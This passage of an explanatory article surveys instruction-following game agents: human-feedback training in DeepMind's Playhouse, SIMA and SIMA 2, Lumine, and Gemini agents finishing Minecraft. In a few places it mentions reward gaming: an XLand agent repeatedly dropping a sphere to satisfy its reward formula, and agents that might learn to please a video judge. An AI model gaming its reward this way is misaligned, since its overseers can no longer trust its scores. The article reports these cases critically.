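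The suite also showed that human-level performance is a vague standard, since average players scored about 73% and experts close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 25, the player had not tried at all, and in 41 the problem was the rating, for example because the rater was very strict or the answer was ambiguous. Guessing also affects the scores. An agent without images did reasonably well on questions, many of which have only a few likely answers, but failed almost completely on instructions.

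### Marking moments of progress

By 2022 the agents succeeded often enough for human feedback to be useful. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022), raters watched recordings from the solver's point of view and marked the moments when the solver made progress towards the setter's goal or moved away from it. For "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", picking up the duck was a positive moment and wandering into the wrong room was a negative one. Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

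Researchers who train language models from feedback usually ask people to compare two answers to the same question. This is difficult in a house, where two episodes can have different rooms, requests and conversations. The team compared moments within a single episode instead. If a rater placed a positive mark between an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂, they took this to mean that the rater preferred the situation at t₂. A reward model, with almost the same network design as the agent, then learned to assign a number U, called utility, to the episode up to any given time:

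```
P(rater prefers t₂ to t₁) = sigmoid( U(t₂) − U(t₁) )

reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)
```

Training raises U across positive marks and lowers it across negative ones. It keeps U similar at two moments with no marks between them, and ignores pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. To get more examples of failure, the team sometimes replaced the instruction with one from another episode, so the recorded behaviour no longer matched it.

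The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, so its rewards over an episode add up to the final utility minus the initial one, ignoring the discount on later rewards. If it picks up the duck, drops it and picks it up again, the drop should cancel the first gain. The XLand agent that kept lifting and dropping a sphere wasn't penalized in this way for dropping it. The reward model also has a memory of the episode, so in principle it could detect whether the agent put a chair back where it had been, which a reward based only on the present state cannot do.

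Raters could also use their marks to teach the agent directly about defaults that the setter never stated. Their guidelines listed knocking over other objects as a negative event, so a careless agent could lose reward even if the instruction was only about a duck. However, the team's measures of success did not count knocked-over objects separately. The guidelines also gave an example of a positive event, which was asking a relevant clarifying question, such as whether the setter wanted the white ball or the red one.

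The agent started as a copy of one trained by cloning. It then practised with replayed setters and the learned reward, while still training on human recordings. In live tests it succeeded 89% of the time, which the paper gives as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another. It beat the agent trained only by cloning, and on harder test situations also beat a cloned agent more than twice its size. On a scripted task of putting one object next to another, cloning had stopped improving the agent, but the learned reward roughly doubled its success rate.

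The researchers also trained an agent with programmed rewards for six scripted tasks. It did well on those tasks but scored poorly on requests from people, presumably because these were much more varied. This is some of the programme's strongest evidence that success on a fixed set of goals does not carry over to ordinary requests, even if the agent has already learned from human language.

Raters need to mark new episodes as the agent's behaviour changes, because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what they have already marked. The team tested this with requests to build towers. They collected and marked 55,000 episodes, trained a new agent, and then repeated the process with another 66,000 episodes from that agent. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people did on this task.

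The method worked better for movement than for answering questions, partly because replayed setters cannot respond if the agent asks which ball they meant. The researchers also warn that raters tend to judge what is happening at the moment. An agent trained on their ratings may avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, such as taking things off a shelf, even when the request requires it.

### What a successful episode consisted of

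The scores measure how often the agents did what a cooperative person asked in a small simulated house. The setters could see what was in the house and mostly asked for things that were possible there. In the Playhouse recordings, solvers spent an average of 39 seconds on each instruction. The hardest test, in 2022, used 162 situations from episodes in which setters were trying to challenge the agent, but even these involved requests such as building a tower from white objects.

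A person could therefore usually tell within a minute or so whether the agent had done the right thing. The raters also relied on this, because they could mark progress only if they recognised it. If someone asked an agent to store food so that it would not spoil, the result would appear days after the five-minute episode ended, so a rater could judge only whether the food looked well stored.

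## What did the first SIMA agent learn across many games?

The Playhouse agents followed ordinary requests, but only in a small house DeepMind had built for them. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach in a much wider range of worlds, including commercial video games not designed for research. Their agent, SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), was a first step towards an agent that can do anything a person can in any simulated 3D world. Its successor, SIMA 2, succeeds about twice as often, but the first SIMA is still useful for studying how an agent learns words because it was not built on a language model.

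### The same screen and controls as a player

SIMA receives the on-screen image and a typed instruction, such as "go to your ship", and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's code, a reward or hidden information such as the location of the nearest tree. In principle, it can therefore be connected to any game that people play with a keyboard and mouse.

Google DeepMind worked with eight studios and used nine games, according to its *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024). In No Man's Sky, players fly between planets and mine them for minerals. In Valheim, they gather wood and fight monsters in a world inspired by Norse myths, and in Goat Simulator 3, they play a goat that mostly causes havoc. The team added four research environments, including a new version of the Playhouse in which the agent could also cook and paint, and the Construction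 Lab, where it built things from connecting blocks.

Commercial games ruled out much of the training that had worked in simpler simulators. A game doesn't record whether the player obeyed an instruction like "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", so it can't supply a reward for doing so. Each copy of a game also needs its own graphics processor, so the team could not run hundreds or thousands of copies at once, as researchers often do in reinforcement learning. And the games don't pause while the agent computes its next move, so the team trained SIMA to predict what people did slightly after each image.

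### Ten seconds at a time

SIMA learned mainly by behavioural cloning, from recordings that the team collected in two ways. Some came from pairs of setters and solvers, as in the Playhouse, except that both players saw the same view of the game. Others came from people who played freely, then watched their recordings and wrote instructions that would have led to what they did. This is a form of hindsight relabelling, which means training on descriptions written after the fact as if they had been the instructions.

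Hindsight relabelling lets people play naturally, but it makes the link between words and actions less reliable. A player might chase a deer, end up at a hut and later write "go to the hut". The recording would contain detours that nobody would make if told to go there. DeepMind's report on the successor, *SIMA 2* (2025), raises this problem for its own recordings, which the team collected in the same two ways. When a setter gives the instruction first, the solver's actions are more clearly a response to it.

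The team mostly trained SIMA on instructions that took less than about 10 seconds to carry out, much shorter than the average in the Playhouse recordings. Abi Raad and colleagues argue that short tasks can be reused in different games, as long as a user supplies the right sequence of instructions. This leaves the planning to the user. DeepMind wanted future agents to handle longer tasks such as "Find resources and build a camp".

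### Pretrained vision, untrained language

SIMA processes the screen with two pretrained models. One is SPARC, from *Improving fine-grained understanding in image-text pre-training* (2024), which learned to match the words of a caption to the image patches they describe. The other, Phenaki, learned to predict video. The team trained both further on data from the games. Other parts of the network, trained from scratch, combine their outputs with the instruction and a memory of earlier steps. The policy then outputs eight actions at a time. As an auxiliary training task, the network had to predict whether the goal had been completed.

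The language encoder turns an instruction into numbers for the rest of the network. According to the *SIMA 2* report, the team trained it from scratch, which limited SIMA to the vocabulary of the annotated gameplay. If no player or annotator had used the word "hearth", SIMA could not have learned that a hearth is a fireplace, because the encoder was not trained on web text.

SIMA's vision models brought in some knowledge from outside the games, part of it from language. One of them, SPARC, was trained on image captions, which encouraged it to group the parts of an image that people describe with the same word. When SIMA learned "tree" from gameplay, it could probably link the word to a category that its vision already distinguished, whereas the word-learning agents of 2017 had to learn to see while they learned words. An agent trained without human language would not have this help, although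 it might have learned useful categories by acting.

To measure how much the pretrained vision helped, the team replaced both models with an ordinary vision network that started untrained. SIMA did substantially better than this version overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only four of the seven environments they tested. (The replacement also had a different design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.)

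SIMA could not write anything, unlike the earlier Playhouse agents, which could ask what a setter meant. A user who saw it heading for the wrong building could type a new instruction, but SIMA could not ask which building the user meant or describe its plan.

### Making the instruction count for more

An agent trained by cloning learns what people usually do in a situation, and this habit can outweigh the instruction. Suppose players who stand next to a tree with an axe almost always chop it. The agent may then chop the tree even when told to walk to the hut. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in a Minecraft agent, which often ignored its instructions and did what it had learned to do before it was trained to follow them.

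SIMA uses a remedy called classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for image generators. They trained a single network to generate images both with and without a label, such as a breed of dog, by randomly removing the label from some of the training examples. When the network generated an image, they exaggerated the difference that the label made. SIMA does the same with instructions. It scores the possible actions once with the instruction and once without it, then combines the results:

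```
guided score = score with instruction
             + λ × ( score with instruction − score without instruction )
```

The scores are logits, numbers that the network converts into probabilities, with higher scores meaning more likely actions. The weight λ sets the strength of the guidance, and at zero there is none. Here is how it works for the agent by the tree, with λ = 1.5:

```
                       walk                          chop
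with instruction       1.0                           1.4
without instruction    0.2                           1.6

guided                 1.0 + 1.5 × (1.0 − 0.2)       1.4 + 1.5 × (1.4 − 1.6)
                       = 2.2                         = 1.1
```

The instruction raised the score for walking and lowered the score for chopping, but chopping still scored higher until guidance was applied. If these were the only two actions, the probability of walking would be 20% without the instruction, 40% with it and 75% with guidance. In this example, any λ above 0.4 makes walking the more likely action.

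*ACG* (2025), a paper on robot control, gives an equivalent formula for probabilities:

```
guided probability  ∝  P(action | image, instruction)
                       × [ P(action | image, instruction) / P(action | image) ]^λ
```

The ratio in square brackets is about 2 for walking, because the instruction doubles its probability, and about 0.75 for chopping. Guidance therefore favours actions the instruction makes more likely than usual, even if they were not the most likely to begin with.

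Abi Raad and colleagues tested SIMA with and without guidance in three research environments. Without guidance, SIMA did noticeably worse but still clearly beat an agent that received no instructions. The effect was much larger in Minecraft, where Lifshitz and colleagues found that with guidance their agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood. Performance was best with λ, the guidance strength, between about 5 and 7, and declined at higher values. *Habilis-β* (2026), which uses guidance in a robot, warns that strong guidance can produce overly aggressive motion.

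Guidance mainly makes an agent more likely to act on an instruction that it already partly understands. It cannot teach the agent new words. If SIMA has not learned the word "hearth", the instruction "go to the hearth" will change the scores very little, or change them in ways unrelated to fireplaces, and a larger λ would only amplify the error.

### Testing whether SIMA used the words

If a room contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent can guess, without using the instruction, that it should cut the carrot. Good tests of instruction following therefore need situations in which several actions make sense, ideally with more than one instruction for the same starting point.

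Many tests in the research environments also included distractor objects. If SIMA was told to lift a green cube but interacted with a distractor first, the episode immediately counted as a failure, so an agent could not pass by trying one object after another.

In other tests, the researchers gave SIMA one goal and then interrupted it with another to see whether it switched. The XLand agents could handle this simple form of correction when the new goal arrived as a code, but SIMA had to respond to a new sentence. Abi Raad and colleagues do not give a separate success rate for these interruptions, so it isn't clear how reliably SIMA switched.

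The full set contained 1,485 tasks in seven environments, from "jump" to "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing". The team chose many of them by starting from verbs that are common in English or came up during play. To decide whether SIMA had succeeded in the research environments, a program checked the state of the simulation. In commercial games, software read on-screen messages where it could, for example to detect that the player had collected something. For the remaining tasks, the team used human judges with at least 16 hours' experience of the game. Typically, five judges rated each video, and the team told them to mark it as a failure if SIMA did something irrelevant first.

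SIMA did best in the Playhouse and WorldLab, which are relatively simple research environments. It did worse in the commercial games and the Construction Lab. Fighting, using tools and building were among its weaker skills, probably because they require precise movements or a good sense of space. SIMA may therefore have understood some instructions that it failed to carry out.

The clearest evidence that SIMA used language is that it did significantly better than the no-language baseline in every environment. Google DeepMind describes the baseline's behaviour as "appropriate but aimless". For example, it might gather resources, because players often do, when the task was to walk somewhere. Some instruction followers show a smaller gap. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model succeeded in 47.8% of simulated tabletop tasks with instructions and 44.6% without them.

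The team also compared SIMA with expert players on a separate set of tasks in No Man's Sky. SIMA succeeded in 34% of the tasks, the expert players in 60% and the no-language baseline in 11%.

The experts' 60% partly reflects how strict the judges were. One player told to "recharge the mining beam" first opened the starship menu, and another told to "mine oxygen" entered analysis mode after scanning. Both presumably understood the instruction and could carry it out. The judges did not know they were rating people, and they sometimes disagreed about ambiguous tasks, so even a perfect player might not have scored 100%. SIMA's score may also leave out some tasks it completed after a detour.

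### Many games compared with one

Training on many environments could help an agent by giving it more examples of common skills, or hurt it by mixing environments with different rules. To find out, the team trained a separate specialist agent for each of the seven environments. Each had the same pretrained vision as SIMA but learned to act from recordings of its own environment alone. SIMA outperformed the specialists in all seven environments, by 67% on average.

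The 67% is a relative improvement. If a specialist completed 30% of its tasks, a 67% improvement would mean that SIMA completed about 50%. The average also gives each environment the same weight, so a large relative gain in a game where the specialist was weak can raise it considerably. Suppose SIMA scored 25% in one game where the specialist scored 10%, and 66% in another where the specialist scored 60%. The relative gains would be 150% and 10%, an average of 80%, but SIMA's success rate would be only about 10 percentage points higher on average.

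SIMA's advantage over the specialists seems solid. For each environment, the team used a permutation test, which estimates how often randomly swapping results between the two agents would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The p-values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.036. However, the team trained SIMA three times and each specialist only once, so a specialist's score could be low because of an unlucky training run.

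It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the variety of the games and how much from the larger number of recordings. A specialist had less data but trained for the same 1.2 million steps, so it might have memorised its recordings. In Goat Simulator 3, where data was particularly scarce, the team guarded against this by testing the specialist every 200,000 steps and keeping the best version, which had trained for 400,000. SIMA still did better, even though this choice favoured the specialist.

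### Games that were left out of training

The team also trained agents on all the environments except one, then tested them on the one left out. On average, these agents scored about 90% as high as the specialist, according to the chart in Google DeepMind's announcement. The no-language baseline scored just above 30%.

An agent could therefore do almost as well in a new game as one trained on that game, but it usually succeeded at different tasks. Agents new to a game could follow instructions such as "go down the hill" and could grab an object of a given colour. Red looks much the same in every game, and the left mouse button usually grabs or interacts with things. Agents that specialised in the game were better at actions peculiar to it but weaker at these common skills. Being able to walk down hills would be little help in using a machine found only in Satisfactory, a factory-building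 game.

The result was especially good in WorldLab, but for reasons that make it less impressive. The tests there relied heavily on general skills such as recognising colours, and WorldLab ran on the same underlying software as the other in-house environments. Its specialist was also probably weaker than it could have been, because some of the WorldLab recordings came from older versions of the environment.

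An agent's success in a left-out game might also come partly from its vision models' earlier training on images of that game. The team had adapted SPARC and Phenaki to images from some of the environments before training these agents, and did not repeat this step with each left-out game's images excluded.

Goat Simulator 3 avoids this problem because neither vision model had been adapted to it. The agent that had never trained on the game did about as well there as the specialist, so transfer did not depend entirely on familiar images. But the game had so little data that its specialist needed special treatment, so the specialist may not have been very hard to match.

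Later tests suggest that the first SIMA's skills did not transfer far. The *SIMA 2* report tested the agent in two games that were new to it, using stricter rules than in 2024. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, it could generally do only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map or picking up an object right beside it. In Minecraft, it completed only two of 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The researchers suspect that it struggled in Minecraft because the graphics are abstract and blocky and the game requires specialised knowledge.

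SIMA could fail to follow an instruction in a new game even when the words were familiar. It had encountered campfires during training, but it struggled when told to find one in ASKA, where they looked different. It seems to have tied the word "campfire" to how campfires looked in its training games.

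## What changed when SIMA was rebuilt on a language model?

The first SIMA learned English and how to act at the same time, from the same recordings, whereas its successor already knew language before it learned to act. The *SIMA 2* report of December 2025 describes how DeepMind trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast language model in Google's Gemini family, to play games with a keyboard and mouse.

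Starting from a language model is the reverse of adding language late, but it still gives some idea of what an agent gains from already knowing a human language and what it still has to learn by acting.

### Key presses as text

SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model, which is a model pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output actions. Many of these models control robots. The design is attractive because the model doesn't have to learn what a campfire is from gameplay. Pretraining has already connected the word with many pictures of campfires and a lot of writing about what people do with them.

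Because a language model outputs text, SIMA 2 writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and ordinary software converts this into presses of any of 96 keys, mouse clicks and small mouse movements. SIMA 2 can also write messages to the user, or reasoning for its own use. Both stay in its memory, along with recent images and instructions, and can affect what it does next.

ByteDance's *Lumine* (2025) describes a similar agent for the fantasy game Genshin Impact and spells out its format. Each output covers 200 milliseconds. It starts with three numbers for the mouse (sideways movement, vertical movement and scroll wheel), followed by the keys the agent holds down in each of six slices of about 33 milliseconds. Turning right, walking up to a chest and opening it might look like this:

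```
60 0 0 ; W ; W ; W ; W F ; F ; F
```

Other researchers have given such models a separate output for actions, or new symbols to represent them. Lumine's developers chose to write actions as text because language models have already learned something about what keys and mouse movements do.

### Recordings with reasoning added

Most of the training data for SIMA 2 again came from people playing games, and the team collected instructions in the same two ways as before. Some players also started from saved positions and attempted set tasks, such as crafting a stone axe. Gemini models generated extra labels. The team cut the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each, then trained the model to predict what the player did.

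People rarely explain themselves while they play, so SIMA 2 could not learn from these recordings to talk or reason while acting. The researchers therefore selected a relatively small number of good recordings and used Gemini Pro, a larger model, to add reasoning and dialogue. They call the result bridge data. For example, if a player who was told to gather wood turns left, walks to a tree and chops it down, Gemini Pro might add a thought about the tree on the left just before the turn and, after the last blow, a message that the wood is ready.

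The added text had to fit both what was visible from the avatar's position and what the player did next. SIMA 2 could therefore learn to follow a thought about a tree by moving towards the tree. But the text is a reconstruction. The player may have been looking for a hut and noticed the tree on the way. Bridge data is similar to hindsight relabelling, except that a model supplies reasons for the behaviour as well as a description of it. (Whether an agent's written reasoning can be trusted is a separate question.)

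The bridge data also included examples of correcting a mistake, following several instructions in a row and standing still once a task was finished.

The team also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data, which was unrelated to games, and found this crucial for preserving the model's existing abilities.

### Practice on tasks that a program can check

After this imitation stage, SIMA 2 practised in the games by reinforcement learning. The Playhouse agents had followed the same sequence, but their reward came from a model of human judgements, while SIMA 2's came from programs. Each practice task had three parts, for example:

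```
saved game     the player is standing near a tree with an axe
instruction    "gather wood"
check          has the player picked up wood?
```

To get enough tasks, the team placed contractors in random positions in the games and asked them to suggest things to do from there. They also ran their checks over all the recordings of human play. If a check showed that a player had picked up wood 12 minutes into a recording, then gathering wood must have been possible shortly before that, so the researchers could create a new task by pairing the instruction to gather wood with a saved game from around that time. They removed tasks that a person could not finish within the time limit.

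SIMA 2 also practised answering questions about screenshots, and some tasks gave it extra reward for behaviour that made it easier to control.

These checks presumably had much the same limits as the programs that tested the first SIMA, so SIMA 2 probably learned to follow requests such as "build a house that looks welcoming" mostly from the recordings.

### Twice as successful on harder tests

DeepMind made the tests much harder than those of 2024. When a program checks for a message on the screen, for example, the message often has to stay there for several seconds, so an agent can't pass by flicking through menus. Some tasks limit how much the agent may do after it has finished. In others, the agent has to complete several instructions in a row. If an agent completed 80% of single steps and its failures were independent, it would complete only about 51% of three-step tasks.

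In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA. It also came close to experienced players with the same time limits, though some limits were as short as three seconds and the players did better without them. SIMA 2 nearly matched people at interacting with things and moving objects. It was further behind at gathering resources and at combat, which includes hunting. To catch a deer in Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly, then chase the deer if it escapes.

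The new rules may have favoured SIMA 2 a little. It learned from its bridge data to stand still after finishing a task, and some of the new tests penalise agents that don't. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because SIMA 2's success rate was also about double on the tasks that people judged.

### Games that SIMA 2 had not played

The team kept Minecraft and the Viking game ASKA out of the action training. For Minecraft, they used 50 types of task from a collection called MineDojo. SIMA 2 completed tasks from 26 of these types, compared with two for the first SIMA.

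Each type of task had 15 starting configurations, and SIMA 2 may have succeeded from only a few of them, so it did not necessarily succeed about half the time. According to the *SIMA 2* report, its success rate was over 10% higher than the first SIMA's in both games. In Minecraft, this must mean percentage points, since an agent that completes only two of 50 task types can't score above 4%.

To see how hard the tasks were, the researchers recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. They gave these players written instructions on the controls and basic rules, and counted only their first attempts, because people learned a new game within two or three tasks. The players succeeded in about 19% of a subset of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of a subset of 25 ASKA tasks. DeepMind concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person new to the game, but warns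 against reading too much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agents tended to explore badly. People would also have outperformed the agents after a few more tasks.

"Unseen" also means something different for an agent built on Gemini. SIMA 2 had not learned to act in Minecraft, but the internet has a lot of writing about the game, and the researchers chose it partly to test how far the agent could rely on what Gemini already knew. ASKA is a better test of unfamiliar situations because it only became available in June 2024. The first SIMA had failed to find a campfire in ASKA. Given the same task, SIMA 2 looked around, said that something in the distance might be a campfire and went to check.

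SIMA 2 could also read text on the screen. In The Gunk, another game new to it, the player cleans up slime with a suction device, and the screen shows the words "absorb" and "hold". From these words, SIMA 2 worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. With a person giving instructions, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game.

### Ripe tomatoes and emojis

Some of the most striking examples are demonstrations, for which DeepMind gives no success rates. When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and went there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its action training used only English instructions. When given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji, it chopped down a tree. A user could also sketch a tree and ask for something similar.

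For longer tasks, the team had Gemini Pro watch the recent video and periodically send SIMA 2 a new instruction. Each time, Gemini Pro also wrote itself a summary, which served as a longer memory. The two together built a campfire by following a diagram. After a user said "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", they moved left when told to go right.

These examples show that SIMA 2 can do such things at least some of the time. To find out how often, researchers would need to repeat the tomato request on streets with differently coloured houses, and try many other indirect descriptions. They would also need to know how often the agent walks to the red house when nobody has asked it to. (Controlled tests of new combinations exist, but mostly for other agents.)

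The demonstrations, unlike the success rates, show that the agent can follow instructions in French. Nobody gave it French instructions while it was learning to act, so it must have used what Gemini already knew about French to connect them to actions, which the first SIMA had no way of doing.

### How much Gemini could do without action training

Gemini supplies much of SIMA 2's ability, but ordinary Gemini models did poorly without training on the gameplay. On the program-checked tasks from the ten training environments, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% and Gemini Pro in 7.0%, even though the researchers put considerable effort into writing prompts that would get the models to produce actions in the right format.

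These models presumably understood most of the instructions. They could have explained in a chat how to gather wood in a survival game, but they lacked the ability to turn that knowledge into well-timed key presses and mouse movements. More knowledge of language helped only slightly, judging by the small difference between Flash-Lite and the larger Pro model.

However, the result depends on the controls. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) shows Gemini 2.0 controlling robots by writing code, without any training on robot actions. A language model may therefore act much better when software handles the detailed movements.

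### What Gemini lost

Training a model on something new can make it worse at what it could do before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The risk seems especially high here because streams of key presses are so different from the text and images Gemini originally learned from. The *SIMA 2* report cites other work in which training on actions alone destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation.

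The team therefore compared SIMA 2 with the original Gemini model on tests of programming, maths and science. This table shows how far its scores fell, as a percentage of the original score:

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Maths (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had solved 60% of the maths problems, a drop of 25.5% would mean that it solved about 45% after imitation.

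The researchers call this "only a minor regression". That seems generous, since the finished agent lost roughly a sixth of its maths score and a fifth of its science score. They also found no significant further loss from reinforcement learning. The programming loss more than doubled at that stage, though, while maths partly recovered. (The maths test comes from a competition with only 30 problems a year, so a few answers can change the score noticeably.)

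SIMA 2 kept most of what these tests measure. But tidying a room requires everyday knowledge, such as that people keep their post and throw away banana skins, and a maths competition doesn't test that. The conversations in the demonstrations suggest that SIMA 2 kept a lot of this knowledge, but they don't show how much.

### Gemini as task setter and judge

DeepMind also used Gemini to help SIMA 2 improve without further human recordings. Gemini took over the setter's role, proposing a task that seemed achievable given the current state of the game. After SIMA 2 tried the task, another Gemini model scored the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team then trained SIMA 2 on these scored attempts and repeated the process.

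The scoring instructions covered whether SIMA 2 had completed the task and whether it had done anything unnecessary. The researchers adjusted them until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings. This took far less human work than training the earlier reward models, because Gemini could already interpret sentences such as "extinguish the campfire".

The team tried this in ASKA, first with a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 initially scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored 50 or more on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

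However, these scores came from the same kind of judge that guided the training. An agent trained on a judge's scores may learn to do things that look good on video, just as the XLand agent learned to satisfy a formula by dropping a sphere. So a rising score alone doesn't show that SIMA 2 got better at the game.

A different test provides stronger evidence because its result doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment. The researchers let Gemini choose the practice tasks and told it to focus on skills that help a player advance. Afterwards, a person gave the agent instructions for an hour of normal play. The agent got much further than SIMA 2 had before this practice and eventually built a shelter.

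DeepMind also ran the process in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that creates realistic scenes a user can explore. After practising in cities, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, SIMA 2 also scored higher on most tasks in natural landscapes. These tasks mostly involved finding the way to something, and they have to be short. According to TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds*, Google has said that such worlds stay consistent for only about a minute.

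### What the comparison with the first SIMA cannot isolate

It is tempting to attribute the doubled success rate to language. But almost everything about the agent changed at once:

| | SIMA | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | learned from the gameplay labels | learned by Gemini before any gameplay |
| Vision | two pretrained models | Gemini's own |
| Output | actions | actions, messages and reasoning |
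| Training | imitation | imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| Data | human gameplay | more games, bridge data, labels written by Gemini and Gemini's ordinary training data |

The model is probably also much larger, and a larger network might have done better even without pretraining on text. Reinforcement learning could also account for a good part of the improvement, since it had helped the Playhouse agents. The *SIMA 2* report gives the maths, programming and science scores before and after reinforcement learning, but success in the games only for the finished agent.

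To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to train a network of the same size on the same gameplay, without first training it on text. They could also remove the bridge data or prevent the agent from writing its reasoning. SIMA 2 also lacks a baseline agent that gets no language instructions, so we don't know how often such an agent would pass the new tests by doing what players usually do.

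The untuned Gemini models scored low, so SIMA 2's success must depend heavily on its action training, not on the language model alone. We don't know how much worse the same training would have worked on a model without language. I expect the difference to be largest in new games and with unusual wording, where the first SIMA had little relevant training, and smallest for simple actions such as jumping.

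### Other agents built on language models

DeepMind released SIMA 2 only as a research preview for a small group of academics and game developers. In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, still presented it as the company's general game-playing agent and did not mention a successor. They announced research in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game with its own economy, to study memory, continual learning and plans that span weeks or longer. SIMA 2 is weak in these areas. It keeps only a short history in memory because it has to respond quickly, and it still struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning.

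*Lumine* shows more clearly how little instruction data such an agent may need. Its developers started with Qwen2-VL, an open model of images and text with seven billion parameters, and trained it in three stages:

```
1,731 hours   gameplay, almost all of it without instructions
  200 hours   gameplay with instructions
   15 hours   gameplay with written reasoning
```

Only about a tenth of this gameplay had instructions. To produce them, people labelled only 165 hours with 38 types of activity, and other models then extended the labels and wrote more detailed instructions.

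Lumine learned most of its control of the game before it was trained to follow instructions there. It then succeeded in over 80% of short tasks, which lasted from 10 seconds to several minutes. Lumine isn't a clear case of adding language late, because it was built on Qwen2-VL, which could already use language well. The developers mixed in about 20% ordinary web data during the first stage to preserve that ability. Instruction training therefore only had to connect language the model could already use to actions it had recently learned.

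After the third stage, Lumine completed the opening storyline of Genshin Impact, which takes people about five hours. It also completed the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail without any training on that game. The two games have the same publisher and share some conventions. Both also tell the player what to do next through text on the screen, so an agent that can read gets many of its goals from the game itself.

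*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines two models to control robots, much like the combination of Gemini Pro and SIMA 2. One model plans the task and gives instructions in ordinary language. The other, a vision-language-action model, generates reasoning as text and then moves the robot.

### Finishing Minecraft without a screen

A language model can also play a game without learning to use its controls. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four copies of Google's newest model in a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents defeated it after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

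The agents wrote short programs, for instance to walk to a certain place and mine all the iron nearby, and never looked at a screen or pressed a key. Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters, carried out the basic actions and returned text about the character's health, position and possessions. An add-on planned routes around obstacles. In total, the agents wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error, and their characters died 605 times. Using the model would have cost about $520 at Google's introductory prices.

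The instructions contained no strategy for the game. To reach the dragon, a player has to make iron tools, open a portal to another dimension, collect rare items there and use them to find and open a second portal underground. The agents supplied these steps themselves and divided the work through the game's chat. To find the second portal, one agent threw a magical object that flies towards it, moved and threw another, then calculated that the two paths crossed at a point 43 metres from the right room.

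In this case, one sentence was enough to specify a goal that took more than a day to reach. An XLand designer would have needed a predicate for the dragon's defeat, and the agent would have had to discover all the steps in between. Gemini 4 Argon had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data, but it didn't always use this knowledge well. The fight with the dragon lasted almost 14 hours, and it took until about 21 hours into the run for one of the agents to point out that crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon.

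The agents also made choices that their instructions had left open. At one point the dragon got stuck, and all four agents jumped into the void and died so that the game would reset the dragon. The instructions permitted any method within the rules, and human players use the same trick. But someone who wanted the characters kept alive would have had to say so. A fifth agent watched for cheating and found none, and the researchers found none in the sample of logs they reviewed.

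Faldor and colleagues describe a single run on the Easy setting. They also note that Mineflayer gave the agents information human players don't have, such as which blocks lie behind solid rock and the dragon's state. They consider playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, as SIMA 2 does, still much harder. Julian Togelius of New York University similarly called real-time play from visual input alone "hard mode", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

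The run can't be compared directly with the 7.0% that Gemini Pro scored on the SIMA tasks, because that model was older and the tasks were different. Still, the run supports the idea that the older model failed mainly at controlling the game. When software handled seeing and moving, a language model could work towards a distant goal without being trained on recordings of people playing. But this approach needs a library like Mineflayer, which volunteers wrote for Minecraft. Most commercial games have nothing similar, so an agent that plays them has to use the screen.

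## How well do these agents handle new combinations of known words?

Researchers measure how reliably an agent understands new requests by leaving certain combinations of words out of its training and then testing it on them. This tests compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. An agent without this ability would have to learn every instruction separately.

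An agent faces a new combination when it knows the word "red" and is told to lift a red duck, but has only ever lifted yellow ones. It could fail at this even if it copes with three other kinds of novelty. A new layout changes where things are, such as which sofa the duck is behind, and XLand created new layouts by generating new arenas. A new game, like those left out of SIMA's training, changes the graphics, the rules and often the vocabulary at once. A new word, such as "dax", has no meaning for the agent until someone teaches it.

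### 34 words and 800 instructions

Suppose an agent's language consists of 10 colours, 20 objects and four verbs (find, lift, push and fetch). It can then receive 800 different instructions of the form "lift the red duck":

```
words to learn:          10 + 20 + 4 = 34
possible instructions:   10 × 20 × 4 = 800
```

An eleventh colour adds one word but 80 instructions. If the agent generalises compositionally, it needs to learn only the word.

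What a test measures depends on which instructions the researchers hold out:

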